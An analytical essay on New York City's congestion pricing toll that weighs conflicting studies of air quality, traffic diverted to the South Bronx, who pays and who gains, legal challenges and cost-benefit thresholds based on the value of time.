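### Air pollution

PM2.5, the fine particles that cause much of air pollution's damage to the heart and lungs, comes from heating and cooking as well as traffic. A cut in carbon emissions therefore doesn't guarantee an equal cut in PM2.5.

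Four research teams have reached different conclusions about particles in the zone. Earthjustice's *Advocates Applaud News of Cleaner Air Thanks to Congestion Pricing* welcomed a Cornell University study that found a 22 per cent fall in the first six months. Spangler (2026) specifies in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* that this figure refers to each day's highest reading. The other estimates come from Cook and colleagues, the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) and a study described in Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026).

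| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell University | Daily maximum PM2.5, first six months | Levels before the toll | −22% |
| Cook and colleagues | PM2.5 at privately owned sensors | A prediction based on other US cities | No detectable effect |
| NYC Health Department | PM2.5, black carbon and two nitrogen oxides over a full year | A prediction based on a highway in Queens | No significant change |
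| Columbia Climate School | PM2.5 at roadside monitors over a full year | Trends at sites outside the zone | −13% |

The results differ partly because the measures differ. A daily maximum can fall sharply when rush-hour peaks shrink, even if people breathe almost as many particles over the whole day. The Columbia team used real-time monitors beside busy roads, while the Health Department relied mainly on more accurate instruments placed to reflect what people in a neighbourhood breathe.

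Still, a 13 per cent fall in PM2.5 looks too large. Vehicles produce about 14 per cent of the city's PM2.5 emissions, so removing 11 per cent of them would cut the total by only about 1.5 per cent. A 13 per cent fall would mean eliminating nearly all of traffic's share. The Columbia team treats the closeness of its 13 per cent to the 11 per cent drop in vehicles as supporting evidence, but the two figures should match only where traffic produces almost all the particles. Traffic's share is larger beside a busy road, but probably not that large.

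The Health Department's study has a weakness too. Traffic at its comparison site, the Van Wyck Expressway, was supposed to be stable, but the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling Appendix* shows that it rose by 4 per cent in 2025. More pollution at the comparison site would make the zone look better, so this can't explain why the study found no benefit. The most likely explanation is that the toll lowered average particle levels by a per cent or two, too little to detect among the effects of weather, wildfires and heating.

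### Districts that feared diverted traffic

Residents of the South Bronx expected trucks to detour through their streets to avoid Manhattan. The Health Department found no toll-related increase in pollution at the monitoring sites near highways, including one in the South Bronx, though one pollutant fell less than expected at the site beside the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway. But Spangler reports that a study by a Columbia public health researcher and colleagues linked the toll to an increase in another measure of particles in the South Bronx, so the question isn't fully settled.

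Traffic data mostly support the Health Department. Between 2024 and 2025, traffic fell by 6 per cent on the Cross Bronx Expressway and 1 per cent on the Major Deegan, which runs through the South Bronx, and truck numbers didn't rise on either. Traffic on the Staten Island Expressway rose by 5 per cent, but it rose by about the same amount at the comparison site. Charles Komanoff's 2025 analysis of trip records found almost no change in average speed in two South Bronx neighbourhoods, from 8.08 to 8.04 miles an hour. Cook and colleagues' first version found that speeds on Bronx roads fell by 2.5 per cent. Later draft slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, report that roads got faster in every area examined, including the Bronx.

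### Who pays and who gains

Cook and colleagues found that the gains in speed were spread across richer and poorer neighbourhoods. Nova SBE Public Policy Institute (2025) quotes an earlier version of the paper in which the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods gained, if anything, slightly more. But these results are about roads, and a faster road through a poor neighbourhood may mostly carry people from richer ones.

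Speed data also don't show who pays. A driver who enters the zone on 240 days a year pays $2,160. That is 1.2 per cent of the median household income in the richest fifth of neighbourhoods (about $182,000) and 4.9 per cent in the poorest fifth (about $44,500), or 3.6 per cent with the discount. Before the toll began, however, the Community Service Society, an anti-poverty group, estimated that only about 2 per cent of poor workers in the boroughs outside Manhattan would pay it on their daily commute. To check that forecast, the city would need to match toll accounts to incomes and count how many drivers receive the discount or the tax credit.

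The clearest inequality is between drivers who pay the toll and those who don't. According to the draft slides, the toll saves 12,780 hours a day for people who drive their own cars into the zone. Drivers on all other private car trips in the region pay no toll and save 89,930 hours, but this is spread over 27.3 million trips, or only about 12 seconds per trip.

Taxi passengers also do better than drivers. They pay $0.75 a trip, or $1.50 with Uber or Lyft, and save almost two minutes. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) call this inequitable and argue that it also weakens the scheme, because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. MTA figures show that yellow taxi trips to, from and within the zone rose by 17 per cent in the first nine months, which fits their concern. But Uber and Lyft trips fell, and part of the rise in taxi trips is due to an older scheme that lets apps send customers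 to taxis.

### Supporters, critics and the courts

Hochul calls the charge a "once-in-a-lifetime success story" that has brought faster trips, safer streets and cleaner air (Post-Journal, 2026). The evidence is strong for faster trips but weak for cleaner air. Other supporters never expected cleaner air to be a large benefit. Komanoff (2026), in *Congestion Pricing Was Never About Air Quality*, had estimated that benefit at $50–60 million a year, compared with $1.4 billion for time saved by drivers and $750 million for time saved by public transport users.

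Cook and colleagues found no detectable change in spending at shops and restaurants or in the number of people visiting the zone, contrary to President Trump's claim that the charge turned Manhattan into a ghost town. Other objections are stronger. New Jersey commuters pay the toll, but the money goes to a transport authority that mainly serves New York. Trucking companies complain that trucks pay $14.40 to $21.60 although they make up a small share of traffic. According to the MTA, truck entries fell by only about 2 per cent, so for most truckers the toll is an extra cost, partly offset by a 5.6 per cent increase in truck speeds.

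The federal government tried to end the scheme in February 2025, but a judge temporarily blocked the attempt in May. Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing with faster travel, cleaner air* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the MTA was asking the court for a permanent order. Suits by New Jersey, the town of Hempstead, a state legislator and the trucking association were also pending. The courts are deciding whether the charge is lawful, which is a separate question from whether its benefits justify its costs.

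### Which weights would change the verdict

The evidence suggests that the city is better off or about the same on average travel time, carbon emissions and air quality, so no set of positive weights on those three measures could make the charge a failure. The weights matter only if the objective also includes something that got worse, which is mainly how much drivers pay.

The draft slides value an hour of drivers' time at $40. At that rate, drivers who pay the toll lose $1.7 million a day after counting the time they save, and other drivers gain $3.6 million. In a version from January 2026, Cook and colleagues report a similar net gain of at least $14.3 million a week. The hourly value needed for the charge to succeed depends on what else the city counts.

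| What the city counts | Value of an hour above which the charge succeeds |
|---|---|
| Only private drivers who pay | $169 |
| All private drivers, ignoring the revenue | $21 |
| All private drivers, with revenue at face value | About $11 |

The last row is a rough calculation. If a dollar spent on the subway is worth as much as a dollar kept by a driver, the toll payments cancel out. The remaining daily costs are $0.35 million to run the scheme, $0.1 million for equipment if its cost is spread over ten years, and at most $0.66 million for the 73,000 vehicles that no longer enter, since someone who gives up a trip to avoid a $9 toll loses at most $9. Dividing the total by the 102,710 hours saved each day gives about $11 per hour saved.

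The charge passes if the revenue counts in full, because all the official values of time mentioned earlier are above $11. If none of the revenue counts, the result is close. The federal value of $21.80 is just above the $21 threshold for a car with one person, and California's $16.45 is below it. That threshold may be a little high, though, because the slides assume that private cars pay $2.2 million a day, while the MTA collected only $1.9 million a day from all vehicles. Someone who thinks the MTA wastes its money can therefore reasonably call the charge a failure for drivers, while someone who expects better trains can call it a clear success.

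Carbon hardly affects this. At $190 a tonne, the reduction in emissions is worth $7,000 to $18,000 a day, compared with about $4.1 million for the time saved, valued at $40 an hour. Even a carbon price ten times as high would add less than 5 per cent to the benefits.

How to count very small time savings matters much more. Most of the drivers' gain comes from saving a few seconds on each of millions of trips. The city could ignore these savings if they are too short for anyone to use, but the case for the charge would rest largely on the revenue. The argument for counting them is that they add up over a year of driving and that a few seconds sometimes determine whether a driver catches a green light.

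Giving strong priority to the worst-off could also reverse the verdict, even if the city counts every second and every dollar. A cleaner who has to drive into the zone twice a week pays $18 a week, gets no discount because she makes fewer than ten trips a month, and saves a few minutes at most. A maximin rule would reject the charge if she were the worst-off person it affected. The city could answer that objection by applying the discount from the first trip, but it would need to know how many drivers like her there are to estimate the lost revenue.
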